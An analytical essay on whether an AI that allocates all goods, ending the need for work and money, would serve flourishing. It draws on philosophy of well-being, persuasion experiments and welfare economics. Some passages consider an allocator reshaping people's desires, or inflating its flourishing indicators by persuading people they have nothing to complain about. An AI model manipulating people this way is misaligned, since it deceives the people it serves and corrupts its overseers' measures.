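# Would an AI that made work and money unnecessary serve human flourishing? The criteria for judging

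## The system to be judged and the questions it raises

The allocator is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that decides what a society produces and who receives it. It shares the output equitably and, with robots doing the physical labour, runs production so well that nobody has to hold a job or pay for anything. The idea combines the older ideas of central planning, in which an authority rather than buyers and sellers decides what an economy makes, and the post-scarcity society of science fiction, in which machines make enough for everybody. Philosophers and economists have several standards for judging such an arrangement, and these sometimes conflict. Many start from well-being, also called flourishing, which means how well a person's life goes for that person.

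### What the hypothetical stipulates

The case rests on three assumptions: shares are equitable, labour is unnecessary, and money is unnecessary. Each leaves more questions open than it seems to.

Equitable shares could mean equal baskets of goods, equal well-being or equal coverage of needs, and an allocator would have to choose one. These are different distributions. If everyone receives the same basket of goods, for example, a person with failing kidneys ends up far worse off than her healthy neighbour. The allocator would also need a rule for what happens when people trade goods and their shares diverge.

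Labour is unnecessary when output no longer depends on anyone working. People could still choose to work, for example by building boats because they enjoy it, and this definition leaves open whether they may sell the boats. Money is unnecessary when nobody needs it to get what they live on. People might still use it among themselves, and banning it would require a further rule that somebody would have to enforce. The planned economies of the Soviet bloc are a poor guide on both points because they kept money and obliged people to have an occupation.

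The stipulations also leave out whether people may refuse what the allocator sends them, and who sets its objective. In *Algorithmic Central Planning*, the legal scholar Przemysław Pałka (2020) observes that a planner can learn from data what resources exist and what people like, but that the designers assume the value that organises the plan (efficiency, in his version) rather than deriving it from the data. An allocator with a perfect record of everyone's tastes would still need an instruction about whose wants take priority when two people want the same thing. Pałka adds that people might make political decisions only when designing or reassessing the system, which would otherwise run by itself on the data it received.

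### A day planned by an algorithm

Pałka also imagines a day in the life of a person under such a system. She wakes rested and cheerful, to an alarm whose tune and time an algorithm chose using data about her and millions of others. Her clothes are comfortable and look good, and she has stopped wondering how they got into her wardrobe. A drone has brought the cooked breakfast she felt like eating. Her device shows when an electric car will pick her up and what work she will do that day. The work challenges her without exhausting her, and she has lunch with people who amuse her. In the evening she goes on a date with a stranger. They see an interesting film and eat a delicious dinner, neither of which she chose, and find they have a lot in common. Her dates usually go this way, and she no longer asks why.

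The planner makes mistakes, so it asks her to rate as many experiences as she can. If she has had too much salmon, she gets beef the next day. If she is tired of films, there are concerts. When this month's job bores her, there are plenty of others, such as inventive work for when she feels creative or overseeing a production line for when she is sick of thinking. She cannot have everything. She can take two weeks in the tropics only once every few years, and nobody she knows can go more often. Now and then the planner lets her choose what to eat, which film to see, whom to meet, or how to solve a problem. She enjoys choosing for a while, but it tires her and her own picks always satisfy her less than the planner's, so she stops choosing for herself.

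Pałka tells the story in the voice of a planner who says "we", and then asks who "we" is. It could be a government, a private firm, a network of firms or some mixture. He says this is of secondary importance to the person living the day.

The case is valuable because the planner succeeds, so anyone who objects to the pleasant day must object to something other than failure. Pałka sets aside memoirs of life under communism, which describe fear and food shortages, because those conditions were plainly terrible and so raise no philosophical problem.

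The story needs some changes, though, before it fits the three stipulations. The woman in it still works, and the planner assigns her the work. Removing the car, the workplace and the monthly job leaves a well-run morning and evening with about eight hours between them, which the planner either fills (with a swim, a class, lunch with friends) or leaves to her. Equity also has to be stipulated, because Pałka's planner aims at efficiency, and the ration of tropical holidays is the only hint of equal treatment in the story. Money doesn't need to be removed, because she pays for nothing all day.

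The woman can complain as much as she likes, and her complaints change tomorrow's dinner. But Pałka does not say what would happen if she sent back tonight's, a gap that matters later.

### Four variants

Depending on how one fills that gap, and the others, the allocator becomes a different institution. Four variants cover most of the ground.

| Variant | What the allocator does | The same dinner under it |
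|---|---|---|
| Full assignment | Chooses and delivers everything a person receives | Salmon arrives. She can give it a low rating and get beef tomorrow, but nothing else comes tonight. |
| Assignment with override | Chooses by default, while a person may refuse or ask for something else | Salmon arrives. She sends it back and asks for an omelette. |
| Equal budgets | Gives everyone the same number of tokens to spend as they like, which nobody can save or give away | She has 100 tokens for the week. She spends 4 on salmon and 30 on a concert, and on Sunday night the rest lapse. |
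| Guaranteed floor | Meets everyone's needs in kind and leaves people free to exchange above that level | A sound plain dinner comes every night. She gets the salmon from a neighbour, for two jars of her honey. |

Pałka's day is closest to full assignment, though the planner on rare occasions offers an override. Equal budgets make it less clear that money has become unnecessary, because a system of tokens and prices looks much like money. But nobody can save up tokens, lend them or use them to hire someone. Under a guaranteed floor, real money may well return, but only for things people don't need.

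Keeping the variants apart avoids confusion, because an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. If it is a grave wrong that the woman never picks her own dinner, that would count heavily against full assignment but hardly at all against equal budgets.

### What stays scarce

Residual scarcity is whatever remains scarce when goods are plentiful, such as particular places, status and other people's time. Robots could build any number of hotels for the tropical holiday, but too many swimmers would spoil the bay they came for. The date depends on the stranger wanting to come. The concert, if it is to be played by human beings, depends on musicians wanting to give one, because nobody will have to work.

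The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh writes that people with a generous dividend and free housing might still want, among other things, a larger house, a rarer experience, greater influence and the satisfaction of having more than the neighbour. No allocator could give everyone that last satisfaction, because one person can have more than a neighbour only if that neighbour has less.

The allocator's hard decisions are about things that are still scarce. It needs no rule for bread if there is enough for anyone who asks, but it must share access to the bay by a rota, a lottery, a price in tokens or a trade in turns, and each method treats people differently.

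### Who predicts such a world

The best-known forecaster of a world without necessary work or money is Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX. He spoke at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum on 19 November 2025, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* (2025). In an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025), he predicts that work will be optional in perhaps 10 to 20 years. He compared it to growing vegetables in the backyard, which some people do because they like it, even though buying them is easier. He also guessed that money would "stop being relevant" at some point, but said electricity and mass would remain constraints.

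Later that month Musk gave a fuller argument to the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, in a podcast that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He said money is a database for allocating labour, so once AI and robots can satisfy all human needs, "money disappears as a concept". Kamath asked what people would compete for if everybody had enough. Musk said he was not exactly sure.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, reports that Musk repeated the claim about money in 2026 to the podcaster Peter Diamandis. In July of that year he told The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that money would be irrelevant within ten years. In the transcript published as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he expects an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of". Musk has an interest in people believing this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision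 of a post-money future got mocked*, notes that he and the investor Vinod Khosla, who endorsed the prediction with qualifications, both have deep financial stakes in the technology.

The argument about labour also covers only part of what money does. Money directs people to jobs, and robots could make that unnecessary. But money also determines which of two families gets the house on the bay, and robots do not change how many houses fit there. Musk nearly concedes this when he tells Kamath that energy will probably be the de facto currency.

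For people without jobs, Musk proposes a "universal high income" rather than an allocator. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* that he used the phrase at the Viva Technology conference in 2024 without explaining how the scheme would work. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he advises governments simply to "issue people cheques", because falling prices will be a bigger problem than rising ones. The scheme therefore keeps both money and prices. Recipients decide what to buy and may save or invest the rest, and nothing in the scheme changes who owns the robots. Khosla's remedy, a universal basic income, also keeps money. Pałka distinguishes redistribution, which evens up the players' chances in the market game or corrects its results, from planning, which abolishes the game. Of the four variants, only the guaranteed floor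 resembles a universal high income, but it provides goods and services rather than cash.

Musk himself recommends a nearer model, the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which vastly superior machines called Minds run a society without money or wage labour. In *The billionaire who did away with money*, a hostile reading of the July interview, the political economists Bellofiore and Vertova (2026) report that Beddoes did not find the Culture all that attractive, because its humans have so little agency beside the Minds. They think this is a real difficulty that Banks dramatises but does not resolve.

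### Possible, rightful, good

Discussions of such futures tend to conflate three questions: whether the system is possible, whether anyone has the right to impose it, and whether its results would be good.

There are serious doubts that such a system is possible. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind could hold the scattered knowledge a planner needs. Pałka replies that phones, ratings and machine learning now gather much of it, though he does not claim to have proved that planning would outperform markets. The economist Ioana Marinescu, who expects full automation eventually, told Rogelberg that she doubts Musk's timetable, partly because robots remain expensive and highly specialised. A society might also have the machines and still not share what they make. Bellofiore and Vertova accuse Musk of confusing the ability to produce with the right to access, since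 people still starve even though the world already knows how to grow enough food for everyone. The hypothetical assumes that the allocator works and shares equitably, so these doubts matter only where a standard depends on feasibility. For instance, if an allocator could learn what people want only by letting them choose, full assignment could not deliver the results its defenders claim.

A good result does not give anyone the right to impose it, just as a stranger who breaks into a house and improves the kitchen has still broken in. A population could also vote freely for an allocator and live worse under it. Pałka holds that a polity should decide consciously whether to adopt one, and fears that people will instead drift into a planned life through many small conveniences. Even a conscious vote would leave a minority who disagreed. Pałka points out that some people like to browse catalogues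 for hours, while others are terrified of having to decide everything themselves. Musk doubts that humans will decide at all. He told Beddoes that they are unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, any more than chimpanzees would be in charge of people.

Pałka describes the same future in two ways. In the hopeful version, people hand over the chores and shopping and spend the time on their families, conversation, religion and art. In the bleak one, a constant flow of new pleasures distracts them so much that they never notice the liberty they have lost. He thinks such a planned world is immoral, but accepts that others may disagree. The breakfast could be equally good and the date equally well matched in both versions, so judging which life goes better requires a view of what makes a life go well, whether that is enjoying it, getting what one wants from it, or doing something worthwhile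 with it.

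## What makes a life go well

Philosophers who study well-being ask what is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories, and treats perfectionism as one way of explaining what belongs on an objective list. Supporters of these theories would judge Pałka's planned day differently.

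### Four verdicts on the planned day

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham valued a pleasure mainly by how long it lasts and how intense it is. A hedonist like Bentham would approve of the planned day almost without reservation, because the woman enjoys nearly all of it and would enjoy it less if she chose for herself. To such a hedonist, it would matter that she didn't choose the film only if that made her enjoy it less.

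John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so that reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. Many people share this intuition and would choose eighty years of full human life over the faint contentment of an oyster, however long that contentment lasted. A follower of Mill would therefore care which pleasures the allocator provides. But an allocator can provide Shakespeare as easily as simpler pleasures, so Mill's view affects what the woman should receive without settling who should choose it.

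Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes better the more of her desires come true. Welfare economists moved to this view partly because choices reveal what people want, while pleasure is in their heads and hard to compare. The simplest version counts only present desires, so a moment's rage counts as much as a lifelong plan. Most desire theorists therefore look at the whole life, and some give priority to desires about its overall shape. Others go by what the person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. For example, an orphan brought up in a monastery may choose to remain a monk over working as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what those lives are like.

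The planned day does well by the standard of actual desires, except that the planner delivers many things before anybody wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on a strict desire theory, giving someone what they would want if fully informed does them no good unless they actually want it. The unexpected film can still count, but only because she presumably wants a good evening. If she also wanted to run her own life, the day would frustrate that desire, and a theorist who gives priority to desires about the shape of a whole life would count that heavily. She seems to have lost the desire, if she ever had it. It is unclear whether she would want the day if she were fully informed, since she no longer asks how any of it is arranged.

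An objective-list theorist holds that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person, and not only because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. How well the woman's day goes then depends on what is on the list. It includes good company and a promising date, so it does fairly well on relationships. If the list includes autonomy, as some do, she loses a little each time the planner chooses for her.

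Perfectionists explain the list by human nature. They hold that things are good for people because they develop or exercise characteristically human capacities. For Aristotle the characteristic human activity was reasoning, and the good life consisted in doing it well. A perfectionist is likely to judge the day most harshly, because the woman reasons about almost nothing that concerns her own life. The planner could send her harder problems, as it already does when she feels creative. She would then exercise her reason on everything except how to live, and the perfectionist would have to explain why that exception matters so much.

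### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known argument against hedonism in 1974 and a clearer version in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the later version, in which a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Friendly beings from another galaxy run it reliably. Everyone else may use one too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. Once inside, you forget that you plugged in. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for the rest of your life.

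His argument has these steps:

1. If hedonism is true, only the way a life feels from the inside affects how well it goes for the person living it.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than an average life outside it.
3. So if hedonism is true, plugging in would be better for you.
4. Most people would refuse, even after setting aside their duties to others and any fear of a breakdown.
5. The best explanation of their refusal is that contact with reality is itself good for a person.
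6. So hedonism is probably false.

Most of the dispute is about step 5. The fact that most people value something does not prove that it is valuable. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't is not making a mistake. The argument therefore works only as an inference to the best explanation, and a better explanation of the refusals would defeat it.

Studies have found that most participants would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's 1974 case to first-year students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven later found that 71% did so with a shorter version. But people also tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in (status quo bias). To test for this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the case, asking students to imagine learning that they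 had been in a machine all along and being offered the chance to disconnect. When the real life on offer was worse than the simulated one, only 3 of 24 chose reality. If contact with reality explained the original refusals, far more of these students should have wanted to leave.

Twenty-four students is a very small sample, and Weijers warns that differences between his group and De Brigard's could explain some of the gap. His own scenarios are more informative. He asked whether a stranger, Boris, should connect, since people may judge more calmly for someone else. In one version Boris had already spent half his life in a machine, so neither choice was simply the status quo. In an early run, 75 of 124 students (60%) said Boris should connect in this version, against 45 of 93 (48%) when he had no such history. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.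 In the final version, 55% chose the machine. Weijers concludes that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience counts.

Someone who prefers to stay in the machine may also have a good reason, since leaving could mean losing everyone they know. Basil Smith has argued that this might explain De Brigard's result without any bias. *Experience machine experiments* reports a survey designed to explore that possibility further. Weijers accepts that lost relationships may have exaggerated the apparent bias in De Brigard's results but thinks a real bias remains. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that biases may explain the refusals, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

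Other philosophers have tried to repair the argument by comparing two lives that feel exactly alike, only one of which is real. Shelly Kagan's example is a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think he would be better off if the love were real. This comparison removes the influence of the status quo but has another problem. Choosing the real life means giving up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. The choice therefore doesn't show that people value reality enough to give up pleasure for it.

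Kagan's case is still closer to the allocator than Nozick's is. The woman in the planned day eats real food and meets real people, so an objection based only on contact with reality doesn't apply to her. But if her lunch companions laugh at her jokes because the planner has told them to, she is in the businessman's position. Nozick also said that people want to do things and to be a certain kind of person. That reason does apply to full assignment, because the planner does so much of what people would otherwise do themselves.

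Two further experiments help distinguish attitudes to engineered pleasure from attitudes to a false world. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that made people feel better but left their perception of the world intact, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which a machine gives every sentient being constant pure pleasure, without a simulated world. Only 5.3% thought it a good future to aim for. Participants may have been judging the morality of everyone's future as well as what is good for each person, so the result is less direct evidence against hedonism than the percentage suggests. It still suggests that few people would approve of an allocator that delivered only pleasure.

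### Wants that adjust, and wants that someone makes

Desire theories avoid the experience machine objection, because a person who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. But some desires arise in ways that make satisfying them seem like a poor measure of how well someone's life is going.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the classic account of adaptive preferences, the political theorist Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person stops wanting something because it is out of reach, through a process she neither chooses nor notices. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which may be wise. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in rural India who lacked a reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about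 their condition until they learned from a government programme that it could be different. A theorist who counts only actual desires would have to say that their acceptance made them better off. Nussbaum instead judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, including being well nourished.

It is harder to say whether the woman in the planned day has adapted in this way. She gave up choosing after she tried it and liked her own picks less, which looks like learning from experience. Someone who had lived under full assignment since birth would be more like the monastery orphan. She might be content never to order a meal, but we could learn little from her contentment about how she would compare the two lives if she knew both.

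In Elster's cases, people's wants shrink to fit what is available. An allocator could also create wants, choosing the ones that are easiest to satisfy. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system may become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to induce, intensify or narrow. Suppose 100 people are each due a holiday. Sixty want to go to a bay that has room for 20, and forty want a hotel pool, of which there are plenty. The allocator sends 20 people to the bay and 80 to pools, and 40 of those 80 are disappointed. If it first persuades these 40 to prefer pools, everyone is satisfied, even though each person goes to the same place as before.

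If we simply count satisfied desires, persuading the 40 is as good as finding them another bay. Derek Parfit challenges this kind of counting with the example of a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. The supply is free and unlimited, so someone who takes it will satisfy thousands of extra desires and gain nothing. A desire theorist can reply that most people have a stronger desire about their life as a whole, which is not to be addicts. The reply works for the drug, but an allocator that shapes desires might also shape the desires people have about their life as a whole.

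Requiring desires to be informed only partly solves the problem. Some of the 40 might lose their new taste for pools on learning where it came from. Others might keep it, just as people keep supporting a football club knowing they do so only because their father did. Parents, teachers and friends give people new desires all the time, and we don't consider a child's love of music worthless because it was learned. In the holiday case, the problem seems to be that the desires changed because pools are plentiful and bays are not. This could happen without anyone intending it. A planner that learns from ratings can improve them by changing either the holiday or the person who rates it, and the ratings alone don't distinguish the two.

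### How strongly AI systems persuade

The holiday example assumes that an AI system could change what people want. The best recent measurements concern political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, each person rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

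Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues themselves and doing about eight hours of paid research. AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

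A follow-up experiment suggests that the AI systems' advantage came from supplying more information, faster. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

This evidence supports the worry about manufactured wants only up to a point. The experiments measured views on policies rather than personal tastes, such as where to go on holiday, and ratings given just after a chat tell us little about what someone will want next year. If people changed their minds because they learned relevant facts, a theorist of informed desire would count the new attitudes as an improvement. But an allocator would have a whole lifetime instead of 14 minutes, and could influence people through what they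 eat, watch and do as well as through argument. The experiments make it reasonable to take large-scale influence on wants seriously, but they don't show that an AI system could make most people prefer whatever happened to be available.

### Whether the person's own attitude decides

A more general disagreement between subjective and objective theories underlies these disputes. PhilPapers' *Well-Being* describes subjective theories as those on which something is good for you only if you have a favourable attitude towards it, or would have one under ideal conditions. Desire theories are the standard example, and hedonism is arguably another. Defenders of objective theories deny that this attitude is necessary.

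If a person's attitudes determine how well her life goes, we can improve it by changing either what she gets or how she feels about it. A subjectivist who thinks only the first is legitimate has to explain which attitudes count, and requiring them to be fully informed may not rule out enough. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician, aware of all her options, whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her. An AI allocating resources would need to decide whether they are right before choosing between helping her count grass and helping her do mathematics.

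Desire theorists hold that something is good for a person because it satisfies a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this gets the explanation backwards. People want to write a great novel, for example, because they think it is worth doing. This is a good reason to doubt the desire theory but a weaker reason to ignore what people want, since a planner can also be wrong about what is worth doing.

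An objectivist can say that the person who has learned to prefer the pool is missing something, whatever her ratings. But an allocator following an objective list might send opera tickets to people who hate opera and record a benefit each time. Some philosophers hold a hybrid theory, on which a good benefits someone only if it belongs on the list and she also enjoys or wants it. Unwelcome opera then does her no good, and neither does satisfying a manufactured craving for something worthless. The theory still allows an allocator to encourage a taste for friendship or music, as a good teacher does. It therefore seems the most defensible standard for a system that can affect both what people have and what they like, though we would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

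An objective theory of well-being does not by itself permit anyone to impose the goods it lists on other people. A person can think that opera would improve her neighbour's life and also think that it would be wrong to make him go.

### Turning flourishing into a measure

An allocator needs a standard it can apply even while philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose one for AI systems and for economies after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. They define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including their surroundings, and divide it into six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. For each dimension, they combine survey answers with other records. For relational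 well-being, for example, they combine reported loneliness with rates of volunteering and social isolation.

The scores combine into a weighted sum, F, in which the weights add up to one and represent a society's priorities. Further weights on individuals can make the total sensitive to inequality. The return on flourishing is then the change in F divided by the resources spent on producing it. Ruan and colleagues also propose an objective for AI systems:

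R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is a conventional target such as profit or output, and α and β are the weights on each part. As goods become abundant, β approaches 1, so flourishing becomes the dominant aim.

They add conditions that a good total cannot override. No important dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, and no substantially affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under other reasonable weights, and the system should do at least as well as feasible alternatives. In their hypothetical example, a firm introduces AI and gets 15% more output with 12% fewer errors, while its workers report less autonomy, security and meaning. Under these rules the firm would have to redesign the scheme, though it might count as a success in a conventional appraisal.

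The framework resembles an objective list with surveys added, and it handles some of the earlier cases well. People in experience machines would report high life satisfaction, but the behavioural measures would show that they had no contact with one another. Other parts are poorly suited to judging the allocator. Wage adequacy, debt and pension coverage would mean little where nobody needs wages or money. Planetary well-being matters a great deal, but the health of a distant forest is not obviously part of how well a person's life goes for that person.

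People with different theories of what makes a life go well may also disagree about how to weight its dimensions. Suppose that one allocator scores 9 out of 10 on emotional well-being and 5 on relational well-being, while another scores 7 and 8, and that they are equal on everything else. If the two dimensions count equally, the second allocator scores higher, by 7.5 to 7. Someone with hedonist sympathies who gives emotional well-being 80% of the weight would prefer the first, by 8.2 to 7.2. Because a result must hold when the weights change, neither allocator could confidently be called better. Ruan and colleagues want public deliberation to set the weights. That could give people with different theories a system they can all accept, but it would not show which theory is right. The measure is much more secure where the theories agree, as they do about pain and preventable illness.

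The larger danger is that an allocator would pursue the indicators at the expense of what they measure. Under Goodhart's law, a statistic that tracks something well may stop doing so once people are rewarded for changing it. Ruan and colleagues recognise the risk, but they also want indicators that organisations can follow in real time, because validated surveys are slow and expensive. An allocator could raise the volunteering rate by assigning people to volunteer, or raise scores for hope and life satisfaction by persuading people that they have nothing to complain about. Thresholds prevent it from sacrificing relationships for comfort, but they don't help if it has learned to inflate the scores for both.

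Ruan and colleagues say that nobody has yet calibrated or validated the framework, and that it should not run as an autonomous target that overrides people's rights. That caution is hard to reconcile with a formula that makes F the main thing an AI system maximises, since the more F counts, the more the system gains from distorting it. The measure seems more useful for independent inspectors, who could gather evidence that the allocator neither collects nor learns from. For the woman in the planned day, that evidence might include how she lives and what she asks for after several months in which the planner chooses nothing for her.

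## Efficiency without prices

Economists often judge an economy by Pareto efficiency, a narrower standard than flourishing. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A person is "better off" here if they prefer their new situation, so the standard counts every preference, including any that an allocator has created. Inefficiency is still a failing, because someone could have had more of what they wanted without leaving anyone else worse off. Two theorems explain why economists expect markets to avoid inefficiency, and both rely on prices.

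### The two welfare theorems

According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone has the bundle of goods they like best among those they can afford, firms maximize profit, and supply equals demand. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, lists the theorem's assumptions. Markets must be complete, so that everything people care about has a price or a definite owner. Buyers and sellers must have well-defined preferences and take prices as given, because none of them is big enough to change prices. There must be no externalities, which are effects on other people that no price reflects, such as factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. People must also be locally nonsatiated, which means they would always prefer some slightly different bundle to the one they have.

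The proof is short and works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium is inefficient. Then some other feasible allocation makes at least one person, say Kim, better off and nobody worse off.
2. At the equilibrium prices, Kim's new bundle must cost more than her old one. Otherwise she could have afforded it and would have bought it.
3. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If it cost less, they could have afforded a slightly different bundle that they liked even more, and they would have bought that.
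4. Added together, the new bundles therefore cost more than the old ones.
5. But firms already maximise profit, so at these prices the economy cannot produce anything worth more than what it produces now. The new allocation is not feasible after all.

In this argument, each person compares bundles only with her own budget and doesn't know anyone else's tastes. This is why the theorem appeals to people who doubt that a planner could know everyone's tastes.

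The second theorem is roughly the converse of the first. In a companion paper of the same year and main title, Perrier gives the classical version, in which prices and transfers of wealth can bring about any Pareto efficient allocation under convexity and some technical conditions. Convexity roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that larger-scale production brings no extra advantage. A society that found the market's results unfair could then redistribute starting wealth without interfering in trade.

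### When people have enough

The first welfare theorem can fail when someone has more than they want. Suppose that bread is the only good. A holds 15 loaves but wants no more than 10, while B holds 5 and wants more. B has nothing to offer that A wants. At any positive price, A is content to keep 15 loaves and B can afford only the 5 she has. Supply equals demand, so this is an equilibrium, but five of A's loaves go to waste even though B would have liked to eat them.

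The proof fails at step 3. A is as well off with 10 loaves as with 15, and there is no better bundle for A to buy with the money saved by buying only 10. At one coin a loaf, an even split of the bread and the equilibrium both cost 20 coins in total, so there is no contradiction. A might give the spare loaves away, but the theorem was supposed to guarantee efficiency without relying on kindness.

An allocator that knew how much bread A wanted would give each of them 10 loaves and do better than the market. It could also put the bread on a table and let A take what he liked. But it has this advantage only if A wants nothing more of anything on sale, because only then does nonsatiation fail. If A would also like to go to a concert, he will sell his spare loaves to help pay for the ticket, and the theorem holds again. The theorem therefore remains relevant in a world with more than enough bread,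 as long as other things are scarce.

### The socialist calculation debate

Prices also guide production, and economists have argued for a century about whether a planner could do without them. Parson (2020), in *Max*, traces the argument to Otto Neurath, who advocated central planning in 1919 and implemented part of his scheme in Bavaria. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1922 that only market prices carry the information a planner needs. Suppose a planner can build a hotel from steel or timber. It may know how many tonnes each design requires, but it also has to know what people elsewhere would lose if the steel or timber went into the hotel. A market price summarises that loss in a single number.

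Oskar Lange answered that planners could find the number without a market. They could post a trial price for steel, raise it when steel ran short and lower it when steel piled up, until supply matched demand. Such shadow prices can guide a plan even if nobody pays them. An allocator could therefore abolish money in the shops and keep prices in its own calculations. But Lange left consumer goods and labour to ordinary markets, so people in his system still revealed what they wanted by buying it.

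Hayek's 1945 argument about scattered knowledge was partly a reply to Lange. He thought the relevant facts were too local and changed too fast for a planner to collect. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. To find the most efficient arrangement, a planner would have to know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. In a last reply, published in 1967 after his death, Lange wrote that an electronic computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second.

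Lange's confidence about the equations has aged well. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, sets them out in their standard form:

x = Ax + d

Here d is what people are to receive, A is how much of each product goes into making the others, and x is the total output required. If each tonne of grain takes 0.1 tonnes of seed and people want 90 tonnes to eat, farms must grow 100, because 100 = 0.1 × 100 + 90. Soviet planners spent months reconciling a larger version of this by hand, whereas modern software can find approximate solutions to problems with trillions of states.

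A planner cannot work out from the equations what belongs in A and d. The equations cover only products that somebody has already invented and found worth making. Samothrakis warns that a planner who started from the 2023 economy would, after much effort, have a perfect 2023 economy by 2030. As a partial remedy, Parson suggests encouraging small variations on existing products, watching who takes them up and adjusting. Martinelli thinks no such remedy can work, because discovering new aims is the job of entrepreneurs and requires a kind of agency that AI systems lack.

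Martinelli presents this as a proof that planning is impossible in principle, but it depends on a factual claim about AI that might be false. An allocator that invented a dish nobody had asked for and offered it to a few hundred people would be doing much of what an entrepreneur does. It would still have to find out whether they preferred the dish to what they gave up for it.

### Asking people what they want

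Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), distinguish between using prices to aggregate information and using them to elicit it. They accept that computers have made aggregation much easier without markets. But people often discover what they prefer only when they face particular options at particular prices, and Hayek, in a later and stronger version of his argument, held that the information does not exist until they do. The woman in the planned day may have no settled view on whether salmon matters more to her than a concert until she has to give up one of them.

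If the allocator simply asks people how much they want something, they have a reason to exaggerate, because they give up nothing by doing so. In the bay example, 60 people want to go and there is room for 20. If the places go to those who say they want them most, all 60 will say that nothing matters more to them. Tokens discourage this, because someone who bids 90 tokens for the bay has 90 fewer for everything else.

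It is surprisingly hard to design a rule that does the same without payment. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal have to divide three holidays between them, one at the bay, one at a lake and one at a pool. They all rank them in that order. On a scale where the bay is worth 100 and the pool 0, Ann values the lake at 80, and Ben and Cal value it at 20. The allocator could try at least three rules:

- It could hold an equal lottery, worth 60 on average to Ann and 40 to each of the others. Nobody has a reason to lie, but the result is inefficient. If Ann took the lake for certain (80) and Ben and Cal tossed a coin for the bay (50 each), all three would be better off.
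- It could send whoever rates the lake highest to the lake and toss a coin between the other two. This is efficient if everyone is honest. But suppose Ann values the lake at only 40. Honesty gets her the lake, and pretending to hate it gets her a coin toss worth 50, so she lies and the lake goes to someone who values it less.
- It could let them choose in a fixed order, with Ann first. This is efficient and gives nobody a reason to lie, but Ben gets the lake and Cal gets the pool even though they want exactly the same things.

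Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved that the difficulty is general. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) summarises the result as showing that no rule that assigns things based on reported values can be efficient, treat everyone equally and be strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Mennle and Seuken (2020), in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, cite a 2001 theorem by Bogomolnaia and Moulin, who found the same conflict for rules that ask for less information, using only people's rankings, under a suitably adjusted definition of efficiency.

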